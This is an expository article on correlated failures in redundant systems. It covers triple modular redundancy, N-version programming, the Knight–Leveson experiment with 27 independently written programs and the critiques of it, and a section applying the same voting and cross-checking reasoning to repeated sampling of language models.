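# Correlated failures in N-version programming and repeated sampling of language models

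## Redundancy, voting and the assumption of independent failure

Redundancy in engineering means using more parts than a job needs, so that the job still gets done when one of them breaks. In computing, this usually means having several units compute the same result and taking the majority answer. Engineers first did this with circuits, and in the late 1970s computer scientists extended it to programs under the name N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the output that more than half of them give. Users of large language models do much the same when they ask one model the same question ten times, or ask several models once, and keep the most common answer.

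All these schemes use extra copies to improve reliability, and the improvement depends on how often the copies fail together. Three fairly reliable copies make a very reliable system if they fail independently, but they are no more reliable than one copy if they always fail together, despite using three times the resources.

### Three units and a voter

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed triplicating a unit and feeding the three results into what he called a majority organ. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out what this would gain for computers in space and in military equipment, where nobody could carry out repairs during operation. Three identical modules receive the same input, and each delivers a 0 or a 1. The voter passes on the value that at least two of them deliver. Let R be the reliability of one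 module, meaning the probability that it does not fail over the period in question. The triple works if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly one fails, which has probability 3R²(1 − R), since any of the three may be the one. The sum is

3R² − 2R³.

Multiplying the R's together is legitimate only if the modules fail independently, and Lyons and Vanderkulk list this among their assumptions.

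When R is below 0.5, the triple is less reliable than a single module. In their worked example, a computer has to run for as long as its mean time to failure, which a single machine does with probability 0.37. By the formula, triplicating the whole machine lowers that probability to 0.31. Dividing the machine into 60 modules and triplicating each one raises it to 0.95, because each module is far more reliable than the whole. If the voting circuits are slightly unreliable, reaching 0.95 takes 67 modules.

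The guidance computer of the Saturn V rocket used this design. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, it had seven modules with an average of ten voted outputs, and a circuit that signalled the ground equipment whenever the inputs to a voter differed. The circuit was there because a voter hides the failures it corrects. If one unit of a triple has failed unnoticed before launch, the output is right only when both remaining units work, which has probability R², lower than the R of a single unit.

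Independence is a fair approximation for failures caused by wear. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a study for the British Civil Aviation Authority, attributes engineers' confidence in hardware predictions to their understanding of how components age and how temporary disturbances arise. The approximation is worse for design mistakes, even in hardware. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

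### From copies to versions

Software does not wear out, so all its faults are design faults. Three copies of one program contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs, so voting among them gains nothing. Voting can help only if the programs differ. In 1977 and 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed having people write the programs separately. Their central conjecture was that the independence of the programming efforts would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions.

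N-version programming starts from a common specification, which defines the task, the data format, the points at which the programs submit results for comparison, and the rule for comparing them. Teams that do not communicate with each other then write the versions, preferably with different algorithms and programming languages. A driver program gives every version the same input, waits for the outputs, cuts off any version that takes too long, and passes the outputs it has received to the voter. The comparison needs a tolerance because two correct programs that do their arithmetic in a different order can differ in the last decimal places. Some problems have several correct answers, which a simple vote cannot handle. The designers must also decide what happens when there is no majority. Simcox suggests that a system with frequently refreshed inputs may ignore an occasional case, while a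 safety-critical one may switch to manual control.

The recovery block, an alternative to voting, runs the versions one after another. If the first version's output fails an acceptance test, the system restores its earlier state and runs the next version. With a perfect test and two versions that each fail with probability p, the block fails with probability p², again assuming independence. Simcox adds that suitable acceptance tests are hard to devise.

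### Faults, failures and wrong answers that match

Suppose the specification asks for the largest number in a list. Version A keeps a running maximum that starts at 0. Version B discards negative numbers as invalid and returns 0 if nothing is left. Version C ignores signs when comparing numbers.

| Input | Correct output | A | B | C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
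| −9, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −9 | 4 |
| −5, −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Each version contains a fault, a mistake in its text or logic that is present whatever the input. A failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. On the list 2, 7, 4, all three versions give the right answer despite their faults. On −9, 4, only C fails, and the vote corrects it. On −5, −3, all three fail, which is a coincident failure, and the vote returns 0 because A and B both give that wrong answer. A and B reach 0 through quite different mistakes, so comparing their program texts might not reveal that they will fail together. C is also wrong, but its output differs from theirs, so a system made of only A and C would have detected a disagreement and could have raised an alarm.

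A version that crashes or returns nothing has also failed. Knight and Leveson defend this definition of failure in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), arguing that otherwise one could make any program arbitrarily reliable by having it abort on every execution.

### What independence would give

Two events A and B are independent if knowing that one has occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so pr(A|B) = pr(A). Here the events are "version 1 fails" and "version 2 fails", on an input drawn at random from those the system will meet. If they are independent, the probability that both versions fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities.

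Take three versions, each of which fails with probability p, and a voter that never fails. The vote is sure to come out right if at most one version fails. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the one that works, and all three fail with probability p³. So the failure rate of the triple is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which is the hardware formula with failure in the place of success. For p = 0.1 it gives 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, between three and four times better than one version. For p = 0.01 it gives 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, almost 34 times better. The gain is roughly 1/(3p), so it grows as the versions improve. Five versions do better still, because three of them must fail at once: at p = 0.01 the rate falls to about 0.00001, a thousandth of what a single version manages.

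The formula counts every case in which two versions fail, whether or not their wrong outputs match. Simcox, who derives the same expression for software, points out that if the wrong outputs never matched, the voter would find no majority in these cases and could report them. The system would then sometimes give no answer, but it would never give a wrong one.

Even a small departure from independence can make voting much less reliable. If p stays at 0.01 but a tenth of each version's failures fall on inputs that defeat all the versions, and the rest are independent, the triple fails at a rate of about 0.00124, four times the figure above. Adding more versions hardly helps, because the shared failures occur on one input in a thousand and the rate cannot drop below that. Measuring only the individual failure rates would not reveal the problem, since each version still fails on one input in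 a hundred.

### Flaps, signals and the hope of less testing

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independent failure in 1984 and published their journal paper on it in 1986, when industry was already relying on separately written programs. They describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system, which moves the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. It runs two programs on different microprocessors, compares their outputs continuously, and disconnects after a short delay if they differ by more than a set threshold. Backup procedures then allow the aircraft to continue flying and land safely. They also describe the signalling that the Swedish State Railways used around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Other engineers had proposed pairs of programs for shutting down nuclear reactors.

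Andersson and Hagelin, in *Computer Controlled Interlocking System* (1981), describe the railway system from the side of its builder, the Swedish firm LM Ericsson. An interlocking is the logic that keeps a signal from clearing until the track ahead is free and the points are locked. About once a second, one computer worked through the state of the yard in two program sequences, designed by two separate teams. The outgoing message combined the command from one sequence with the check bits from the other, and equipment outside the computer had to compare the results before a signal could change. But both sequences worked from a single mathematical description of the safety conditions, stored twice in memory. Signal and traffic experts had examined that description in detail, and the engineers had tested it in a simulator, but any mistake that survived these checks would have reached both programs,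 however carefully the teams were kept apart.

Neither system takes a majority vote, since each has only two programs and can fall back on a safe state. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), calls this a fail-safe pair. If failures are independent, both programs fail with probability p², about a third of the triple's failure rate. At p = 0.01, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most 0.0001, compared with 0.000298 for the triple. But the pair also stops whenever one program fails alone, which happens on nearly 2 percent of inputs in this example. A railway can tolerate these stops more easily than a system that has to keep working, for which a third version and a voter are useful. The pair is still dangerous when both programs give the same wrong answer, because that triggers no alarm.

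If versions failed independently, three programs that each failed once in a hundred inputs could, by majority vote, match one that failed once in about 3,400, so a developer might spend less on perfecting each of them. Avizienis wrote in 1984 that by combining versions which had not gone through verification and validation testing "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability", a passage that Knight and Leveson quote in their reply. They also report that someone had suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

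N-version programming was also meant to make testing cheaper, since working out the correct output for thousands of test cases by hand is slow and expensive. In back-to-back testing, one runs two versions on any number of inputs, accepts every output on which they agree, and investigates the rest. This method cannot detect errors when both versions give the same wrong answer. A project that tested its versions this way and then relied on them to check each other would therefore depend on independent failure both in testing and in service, and the comparison in service would miss the same errors that testing had missed.

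Having teams write programs without communicating does not by itself make the programs fail independently, because independent failure is a statistical property of how the programs behave. Avizienis expected a "low probability" of similar errors, but Knight and Leveson object that this cannot be tested without a number. They chose statistical independence as the hypothesis for their experiment because it has an exact meaning.

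### The same schemes with language models

A language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and repeated sampling uses this variation by asking it several times. No team has to write a second program, so an extra version takes only the computing time of one more run.

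The simplest use of repeated sampling is to retry. The model attempts a task, a test checks the result, and the model tries again if the result fails. This is a recovery block in which one model supplies all the versions. If each attempt fails with probability 0.5 and the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row fail is about 3 percent. But the attempts may all fail for the same reason, for instance because the model misreads the question in the same way every time, and then retrying doesn't help.

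When no test is available, one can instead vote over the samples, commonly by plurality, which picks the most common answer even if it gets less than half the votes. A plurality vote can succeed even when the model is usually wrong, provided its wrong answers vary. If 40 percent of samples give the right answer, that answer wins when the other 60 percent are spread over many wrong answers, but loses when they all give the same one. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the wrong samples always agree.

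Using fresh random numbers for each run does not guarantee the independent failures that the formula assumes. Suppose a model always answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and always gets the other 20 percent wrong. Its failure rate over all questions is 0.2, so 3p² − 2p³ predicts a failure rate of 0.104 for a vote of three samples. The vote still fails at a rate of 0.2, because when one sample fails on a question, the others do too.

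Polling several models is closer to N-version programming as Chen and Avizienis proposed it than repeatedly sampling one model is. Different companies train the models, often with different methods, much as different teams write the programs. The benefit depends on whether the models fail on different questions and, when they fail on the same ones, whether they give different wrong answers.

In a cross-check, one model judges, tests or compares another's work. If the answering model is wrong on 10 percent of questions and the checker misses 10 percent of wrong answers, then 1 percent of all answers are both wrong and approved. This assumes that the checker misses the answering model's mistakes no more often than it misses anyone else's. A checker that would have given the same wrong answer itself may well approve it, and such shared mistakes push the figure from 1 percent towards 10.

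## The Knight–Leveson experiment: 27 programs and one million tests

By 1984 several groups had already found matching mistakes in separately written programs. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults in one experiment, engineers at the Halden reactor project found a common fault during practical tests, and J. R. Taylor reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe. But none of these groups had set out to measure whether versions fail independently. Two other projects had relied on back-to-back testing, so they would have missed any mistake that both versions shared. John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test independence. They needed many versions, a very large number of inputs, and a source of correct answers other than the versions themselves.

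### The launch interceptor problem

Knight and Leveson asked for a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had used it in an earlier study with three versions. The requirements had proved ambiguous in that study, so they rewrote them before giving them to anyone. They also printed the full specification in their paper, so forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) could give it to AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

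The input consists of 2 to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes, and 19 numerical parameters. The program determines whether each of fifteen "launch interceptor conditions" holds. Condition 1 holds if at least one pair of successive points is farther apart than a given length. Condition 2 holds if at least one set of three successive points does not fit inside a circle of a given radius, and condition 3 if at least one such set forms an angle that differs from a straight line by more than a given amount. Others concern the areas of triangles, the quadrants in which points lie, or their distance from a line. Conditions 8 to 12 repeat earlier ones for points that have a given number of other points between them, and each of the last three requires two such tests to succeed.

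The program then combines the conditions in pairs, using an input table that gives AND, OR or "not used" for each pair. It enters the results in a 15-by-15 array, writing "true" where a pair is not used. For example, if condition 1 is false and conditions 2 and 3 are true, joining 1 and 2 with AND gives false, while joining 1 and 3 with OR gives true. The input also specifies which of the fifteen rows matter, and the program gives the launch signal only if every entry in those rows is true.

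Each run produces 241 true-or-false values: 225 in the array, 15 in a vector, and the launch decision. Only the launch decision is a real output of the system, but Knight and Leveson compared all 241 values. This exposes more mistakes, because a program that gets condition 9 wrong may still produce the right launch decision if another row has already blocked the launch.

In the earlier study, rounding differences had also made correct programs appear to disagree. Knight and Leveson therefore supplied a function that compares two real numbers to six significant digits, and told the programmers to use it for every such comparison.

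### Twenty-seven programmers, working apart

Students in graduate and senior-level computer science classes wrote the programs in Pascal, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Knight and Leveson explained the purpose of the experiment, stressed that the programs had to be independent, and told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They let the students use any reference books and consult mathematicians, reasoning that two companies might well use the same textbooks too. Students asked questions about the requirements by email so that nobody would accidentally give a hint in conversation. If a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. The students could choose their own development methods.

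Of the 26 programmers who returned a questionnaire, 14 were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Twenty-one had less than a year of programming experience outside their studies, and two had more than five. On average they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging and testing it. Their estimates of their programs' reliability ranged from 0.75 to 1.0, and most of the programs were more reliable than estimated.

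Each student received fifteen inputs with the expected outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated inputs, and Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program. Using the same set for all the programs would have removed any fault it exposed from every version, artificially lowering the number of common faults.

An acceptance test of 200 random inputs removes gross errors but can miss rarer ones. The worst of the accepted programs later failed on 0.97 percent of its inputs. A program with that failure rate passes the acceptance test with probability 0.990344²⁰⁰, or about 14 percent. One that fails on 100 inputs in a million passes about 98 percent of the time.

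### One million inputs

The million tests ran from May to September 1984 on fifteen computers at Virginia and at NASA's Langley Research Center. All 27 versions processed the same inputs, and each version took several hundred hours of computer time. Knight and Leveson drew the inputs at random from a distribution that Boeing staff considered realistic for such a system. They argue that each input corresponds to an unusual event in the sky, since radar echoes mostly repeat from one scan to the next. If one such event came every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

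A twenty-eighth program, which Knight and Leveson call the gold program, supplied the correct answers. The Research Triangle Institute had written it in FORTRAN and run it on several million test cases. Knight and Leveson translated it into Pascal and had colleagues at Virginia go through it step by step. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's, or if it crashed, for example by taking the square root of a negative number.

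The reference program could have been wrong. If it had shared a fault with all 27 versions, the experiment would have missed some coincident failures, which would only strengthen the result. If it had been wrong where the versions were right, many versions would have appeared to fail together. The results are evidence against this second possibility, because no more than eight versions failed on any input. At least 19 of the 27 therefore agreed with the reference program on all 241 values in every test.

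### How often versions failed, and how often together

The individual programs were reliable. Six of them never failed in a million runs, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. The other four failed 1,149, 1,368, 2,297 and 9,656 times, and the last of these, version 22, accounts for about half of all the failures in the experiment. The average failure rate was 0.0007.

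At least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, roughly one in thirteen of the inputs on which any version failed. The next table gives the breakdown. Its right-hand column is not from the paper. It is calculated from the 27 published failure counts and gives the number of inputs expected if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
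|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126.3 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 73 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 32 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | 12 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 2 or more | 1,255 | 126.8 |

Exactly two versions failed on the same input about four times as often as independence predicts, and the gap is far greater for larger groups. If failures were independent, three or more versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs, but in the experiment this happened 704 times in one million. Three versions failing together are enough to defeat a majority vote among five.

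Two versions that fail on the same input may get different values wrong out of the 241. If both get the same value wrong, they must give the same answer for it, because each value is either true or false.

Versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so shared lectures do not explain all the coincidences. For each pair of one Virginia and one Irvine version, Knight and Leveson counted the inputs on which both failed. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 of those inputs. Version 20 failed only 936 times in all, so independence predicts 0.3 joint failures for this pair. Version 25, from Irvine, failed 97 times, and Virginia's version 3 failed on 94 of those inputs. In the first analysis of the common faults, every fault appeared in versions from both schools. Failures also coincided between programmers with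 very different experience, such as an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming and a Virginia student who had never programmed professionally.

The overlap is uneven, though. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same test as a Virginia program. Version 22 failed 9,656 times and shared only 52 of those failures with version 3, compared with about 22 expected under independence. Most of version 22's failures occurred on tests that no other version failed. Averaging over all pairs would hide the difference between programs that fail almost separately and programs that fail on nearly the same tests.

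### The test of independence, step by step

The table suggests the answer, but Knight and Leveson wanted a formal test. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they were trying to refute, was that each version has its own fixed probability of failing on any random input and that the versions fail independently. They then calculated the probability of a coincident failure in three steps.

Let p1 to p27 be the failure probabilities of the versions, which they estimated from the observed counts, so that p22, for example, is 9,656 divided by a million. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on an input is the product of the individual success probabilities:

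P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27).

The probability that exactly one version fails is a sum of 27 terms, one for each version that might be the one to fail. To get the term for version 1, take P0, divide out that version's success probability, and multiply by its failure probability instead:

P1 = P0·p1/(1 − p1) + P0·p2/(1 − p2) + … + P0·p27/(1 − p27).

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more versions fail:

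Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

Calculating from the paper's table of failures gives a P0 of 0.981165, a P1 of 0.018708 and a Pmore of 0.000127. Independent versions would have produced about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data, also gives 127. The observed number is almost ten times as large.

Some difference between the two numbers would arise by chance, and the last step measures how much. If every input has the same probability Pmore of defeating two or more versions, the number K of such inputs among n follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. It has mean n·Pmore and standard deviation √(n·Pmore(1 − Pmore)). With n at one million, it is close to a normal distribution, so one can express the gap between observation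 and expectation as a number of standard deviations:

z = (K − n·Pmore) / √(n·Pmore(1 − Pmore)).

The standard deviation is about 11.3, and the observed K of 1,255 is roughly 1,128 above the expected 127. Knight and Leveson report a z of 100.51. The printed failure counts give 100.2, but the difference is too small to matter. Under the null hypothesis, z would exceed 2.33 only one time in a hundred, so they rejected independence at the 99 percent level. The evidence is considerably stronger than that level requires.

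The method has two weaknesses, but neither affects the outcome. The normal approximation becomes unreliable for very rare events, as Shape of Code points out, but today's software can compute the binomial probabilities exactly. The failure probabilities are also estimated from the same million runs. However, every version would have had to fail about three times as often as it did for independent versions to produce 1,255 coincident failures, and counts of this size are not uncertain by a factor of three.

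The test uses only the programs' behaviour, on the grounds that a shared failure is equally bad for the user whatever its cause. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore does not explain why the versions failed together, and finding the causes requires reading the programs.

### Mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs and corrected all of them. If a programmer made the same mistake in two similar launch conditions, they counted two faults. The number of faults in a program is a poor predictor of how often it fails. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed more than ten times as often.

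Many faults occurred in only one program. One programmer forgot to assign a result on one path through a function, which then returned whatever was in memory, and this caused 607 failures. Another wrote `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, so a test on three points used a wrong coordinate for one of them. That program still passed its 200 acceptance tests and failed only 1,297 of the million tests.

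About half of the faults, however, involved two or more programs. The paper explains two of these in detail. In the first, four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, and the supplied comparison function compares only six digits, so it can treat different angles as equal.

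Condition 3 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the condition requires an angle smaller than π − 0.0003, about 3.14129 radians, and three radar points form an angle of 3.14100. To six digits the angle is smaller, so the condition holds. But the two cosines, −0.99999996 and −0.99999982, are equal to six digits, so a program that compares them treats the angles as equal and the condition as false.

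This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Eight is still far more than chance would give, since independence would predict about 0.25 such inputs even if each version had failed 206 times. The four programs contained the same mistake but mostly failed on different inputs, presumably because they computed the angles in different ways and so met the rounding limit in different borderline cases.

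The second common fault concerns three points on a straight line. A program can detect them by choosing one point as the vertex and computing the angle between the directions to the other two. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the angle is 0 degrees if the vertex is (0, 0) and 180 degrees if it is (1, 0). A program using this method must check for both values. More than one programmer checked only for 0, and so missed every case in which the vertex was the middle point.

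The same omission caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, because the two algorithms used the faulty check differently. The first version also failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. If two versions with these failure counts failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.009.

Knight and Leveson attribute the first fault to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a lack of understanding of geometry. In their view, neither came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. A clearer specification would therefore probably not have prevented these faults. Stricter separation of the programmers probably would not have either, because they had arrived at the same misconceptions independently.

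### Different mistakes that fail on the same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced each version's failures to the responsible faults. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which they take as a sign that some parts of the problem were simply harder than others. The questionnaires support this, since the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been most difficult. But in other cases apparently different errors also caused correlated failures, so making the programmers' methods sufficiently different may not remove the problem.

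Knight and Leveson were puzzled at first that programs failed on the same inputs even though some of the faults lay in entirely unrelated parts of the code. They explain that a given input takes each program along one path through its code, and the statements on that path together compute a function of the input. The program fails if that function gives the wrong value for that input. Two programs can therefore have faults in quite different places and still fail on the same inputs.

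The two list programs that both returned 0 for a list of negative numbers are a small example of this, and the same could happen in the launch problem. Suppose program A divides by the area of the triangle formed by three points when testing whether they fit in a circle. It crashes when the points lie on a line, because the area is zero. Program B handles points on a line separately but checks only for an angle of 0, so it fails when the vertex is the middle point and the angle is 180 degrees. A therefore fails on every input where B fails.

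A and B share an input that they both handle badly. Brilliant and colleagues conclude that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in various parts of the solution, and they give a formal model of the effect. They also doubt that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have made much difference to the number of such faults.

An appendix by Paul Ammann and Knight to *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, examines these special cases more closely. Ammann and Knight took an input on which one of the 27 programs failed and varied only two coordinates of the radar points over a fine grid to see where the program failed. At the resolution of the grid, the failing inputs formed solid patches with no correct outputs inside them. The patches differed greatly in size. The grid spacing was 0.2 for one fault, on a radar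 field that runs from −40 to 40 in each direction, but another fault required a spacing of 0.000001.

Patches this small help to explain how a program can pass 200 random tests with a fault in it. Ammann and Knight also tried to use the patches' small size to avoid failures. They moved every radar point a small distance in a random direction, which a real system could justify because radar measurements are imprecise, and ran the same program again. The larger the shift, the more likely the input was to leave the patch and get a correct answer, but the chances varied widely from fault to fault. The scheme varies the data instead of the program, and it works only if the program handles inputs near the failing ones correctly.

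### What the authors concluded

In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson conclude only that the versions did not fail independently for this particular problem, rejecting the assumption of independence at the 99 percent level. They say that the result may or may not extend to other programs, and that others would have to repeat the work before anyone could generalise. Their programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, were much smaller than most real-time systems, so they say the result applies only to duplicating small pieces of a large system. They think this is the more likely case in practice anyway, because few projects could afford to write everything two or three times.

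Knight and Leveson concluded that a system of N versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts under independence, not that N-version programming fails to work or that nobody should use it. A builder might still reach the required reliability with a larger N if the calculation allowed for coincident errors, as a model published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 does. For systems on which lives depend, they advised that the use of the technique "should be deferred until further evidence is available". When they answered critics in Avizienis's group in 1990, they quoted a version of this advice that applies only if the system's reliability analysis has assumed independent failures. A copy of the original paper in MIT's archive lacks that condition.

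Knight and Leveson also left open why so many faults were common to several programs. Certain parts of any problem may be hard for everyone and lead different people to the same mistakes. Alternatively, programmers may make many kinds of mistakes, but compilers and testing catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared. If the second explanation is right, testing each version thoroughly before putting it into a voting system would reduce the number of faults but raise the proportion that voting cannot correct. The two explanations cannot be separated using the 1986 data, because Knight and Leveson did not record the faults that the students fixed while debugging.

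Engineers who build redundant hardware look for ways all the units could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on luck to make separate designs differ. Knight and Leveson suggest that software may need similar techniques, which they expect will be hard to find.

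## The objections to the experiment, and what voting still gained

Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, did not accept that the 1986 result was evidence against N-version programming, which Avizienis had proposed with Liming Chen. Over the next few years they argued that Knight and Leveson had tested their own careless method of writing several programs, and that UCLA's stricter method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

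### Objections to the programmers and their programs

Avizienis wrote that the results reflected "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method of the earlier UCLA experiments and that their programs were better. Their average version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, while Kelly's 18 programs had failed on 27 percent of 100 inputs, though they concede that Kelly may have chosen difficult ones. Avizienis also complained that they had not documented how they kept the programmers apart, but the 1986 paper describes this, and some of the programmers lived 3,000 miles from each other. The reply rebuts the charge that the programs were unusually bad, but it doesn't settle whether a stricter process would make failures overlap less. Knight and Leveson said that only a controlled comparison of two processes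 on the same problem could settle that, and nobody had run one.

The objection to student programmers was partly about working conditions. The Virginia and Irvine students had each worked alone on a class project, while UCLA's programmers had worked in pairs for twelve weeks in the summer on a full-time research salary. Knight and Leveson pointed out that all these experiments had used students, and could not see why pay or the season should stop two people from making the same mistake. They suspected that students' errors might even be more random than professionals'. Their reply addresses the objection about working conditions but does not settle whether professionals would have done better. Shape of Code reports that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and attributes the higher rate in 1986 to the use of students. But the test of independence already allows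 for each program's own failure rate, so a high rate cannot by itself explain the excess of coincident failures.

Avizienis and Lyu also thought the problem too small. Its specification was six pages long, while the flight control problem in UCLA's experiment with Honeywell had a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's Pascal program was small too, because it had 1,288 lines and a medium-sized program has at least 50,000. Much of UCLA's longer specification prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate values for the versions to compare. UCLA's scheme could also repair a failed version by giving it the internal state of the others, which works only if all the versions keep the same variables. After one team's extra variables caused a disagreement, the UCLA group proposed a rule against them. Knight and Leveson concluded that the six designs were practically identical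 and that the longer specification had therefore reduced diversity.

Bishop makes a better objection to the launch problem. Many of its conditions hold if any one set of radar points meets a criterion. A program can therefore misjudge one set and still evaluate the condition correctly whenever another set meets the criterion. Its mistake shows only on inputs where no other set does, so unrelated mistakes in two programs tend to appear on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred, so the launch problem may be close to a worst case.

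The last complaint about the programs was that they had not been tested enough. Joseph considered 200 acceptance inputs far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson had never claimed otherwise, and had intended that test only to keep unsuitable versions out of the experiment. Kelly claimed that related faults occur in versions that have not been tested systematically. Knight and Leveson replied that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, however the programmers had tested their versions. In a study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. A programmer who overlooks a case when writing a program may well overlook it when choosing test data.

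Testing can still greatly improve the individual versions. Bishop describes a later flight control experiment, UI/Rockwell, in which Lyu and a colleague used UCLA's improved method and far more acceptance testing. Seven of the 12 versions had no known fault after the first acceptance test, and 11 had none after the second. No mistake occurred in more than two versions. The critics were therefore right that a better process produces better programs with fewer shared faults, although this experiment also used a different problem and different programmers.

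### Objections to the scoring

Avizienis and Lyu mistakenly wrote that the experiment had reduced 241 conditions to a single true-or-false value, when in fact Knight and Leveson had compared all 241 values. Kelly had raised a more serious objection in 1986. The experiment counted a version as failed if any of its values was wrong, so two versions with errors in different values counted as failing together, although voting on each value separately might have corrected both. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote value by value and reported identical results.

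This also answers Joseph's objection that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. The repeated vote would have corrected versions that were wrong on different values, so where it failed, the versions must have been wrong on the same ones. Joseph's distinction between similar and different wrong outputs still matters for a system that can stop safely when its programs disagree, such as the railway interlocking in Gothenburg.

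### Few identical faults at UCLA

The UCLA/Honeywell experiment was the critics' main evidence that independence could be achieved. Six teams each wrote the flight control program in a different language. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them. Later testing exposed five more faults, again with one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. Bishop traces the shared faults to procedural slips, namely an illegible passage and a specification change that somebody failed to act on. Avizienis and Lyu presented these counts as contradicting the 1986 result.

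But counting identical faults does not show whether failures are independent. As the 1986 programs showed, versions with the same fault may mostly fail on different inputs, and versions with unrelated faults may fail on the same inputs. A test of independence needs each version's failure rate, which the UCLA group did not publish.

They had also run too few inputs to say much. According to the reply, the six programs processed 1,000 inputs in simulated use. Among six programs drawn at random from the 27 in the 1986 experiment, two or more fail together on about 150 inputs in a million. A run of 1,000 inputs would therefore show no coincident failure about six times out of seven, even though those programs were far from independent.

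Knight and Leveson also noticed that identical faults made up two of the five found after acceptance, compared with two of the 82 found before it. The numbers are tiny, but the difference fits their 1986 suggestion that testing removes individual slips more readily than shared misconceptions.

### Twenty versions for NASA

Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including both Knight and Kelly, reported a larger experiment in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program. According to *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, teams of two wrote the versions under controlled conditions and sent in more than 200 questions about the specification. The program processes data from an instrument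 with more acceleration sensors than it needs, and has to detect faulty sensors and estimate the acceleration from the rest.

System tests before the experiment had found 61 distinct faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that fewer than 12 percent of them showed any positive correlation, but that some appeared in as many as 14 versions. Most of the shared faults were trivial, but two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

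The finished versions then processed about 921,000 inputs under six simulated sensor conditions. Walker and Caglayan (1991) report in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* that no version failed on 845,268 inputs, one failed on 53,933, two failed on 21,173, and between three and eight failed on the remaining 372. Ten of the twenty versions had no known fault, and two, from UCLA and Illinois, produced nearly 99 percent of all failures.

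These two programs failed on roughly 54,000 and 42,000 inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about 2,500 inputs, but they failed together on 21,135. Both teams had forgotten to reset the best estimate of acceleration after the program marked the whole sensor system as failed, which probably explains much of the overlap. Some of the excess may also come from pooling easy and hard sensor conditions.

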